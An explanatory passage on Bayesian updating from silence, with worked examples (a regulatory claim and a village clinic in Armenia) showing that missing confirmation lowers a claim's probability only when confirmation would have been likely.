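> odds after silence = odds before × P(silence | true) / P(silence | false)

Suppose the Tarvolin claim starts with a 20% chance of being true, and that nobody would confirm it if it were false. On the day the memo appears, there might be a 10% chance that a genuine change would already be on the regulator's website, so finding nothing there multiplies the odds by 0.9 and lowers the probability only to 18%. After a month, that chance might be 95%, so finding nothing multiplies the original odds by 0.05 and lowers the probability to about 1%.

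For the village clinic in Armenia, a lack of coverage may never be informative. If there is only a 5% chance that anyone would write about the clinic's decision within a year, a year without confirmation lowers the probability that the claim is true from 20% to 19%. Likewise, the lack of a fact-check is no evidence that a claim is true if fact-checkers were unlikely to notice it. In both cases, "unconfirmed" is a more accurate answer than "false".
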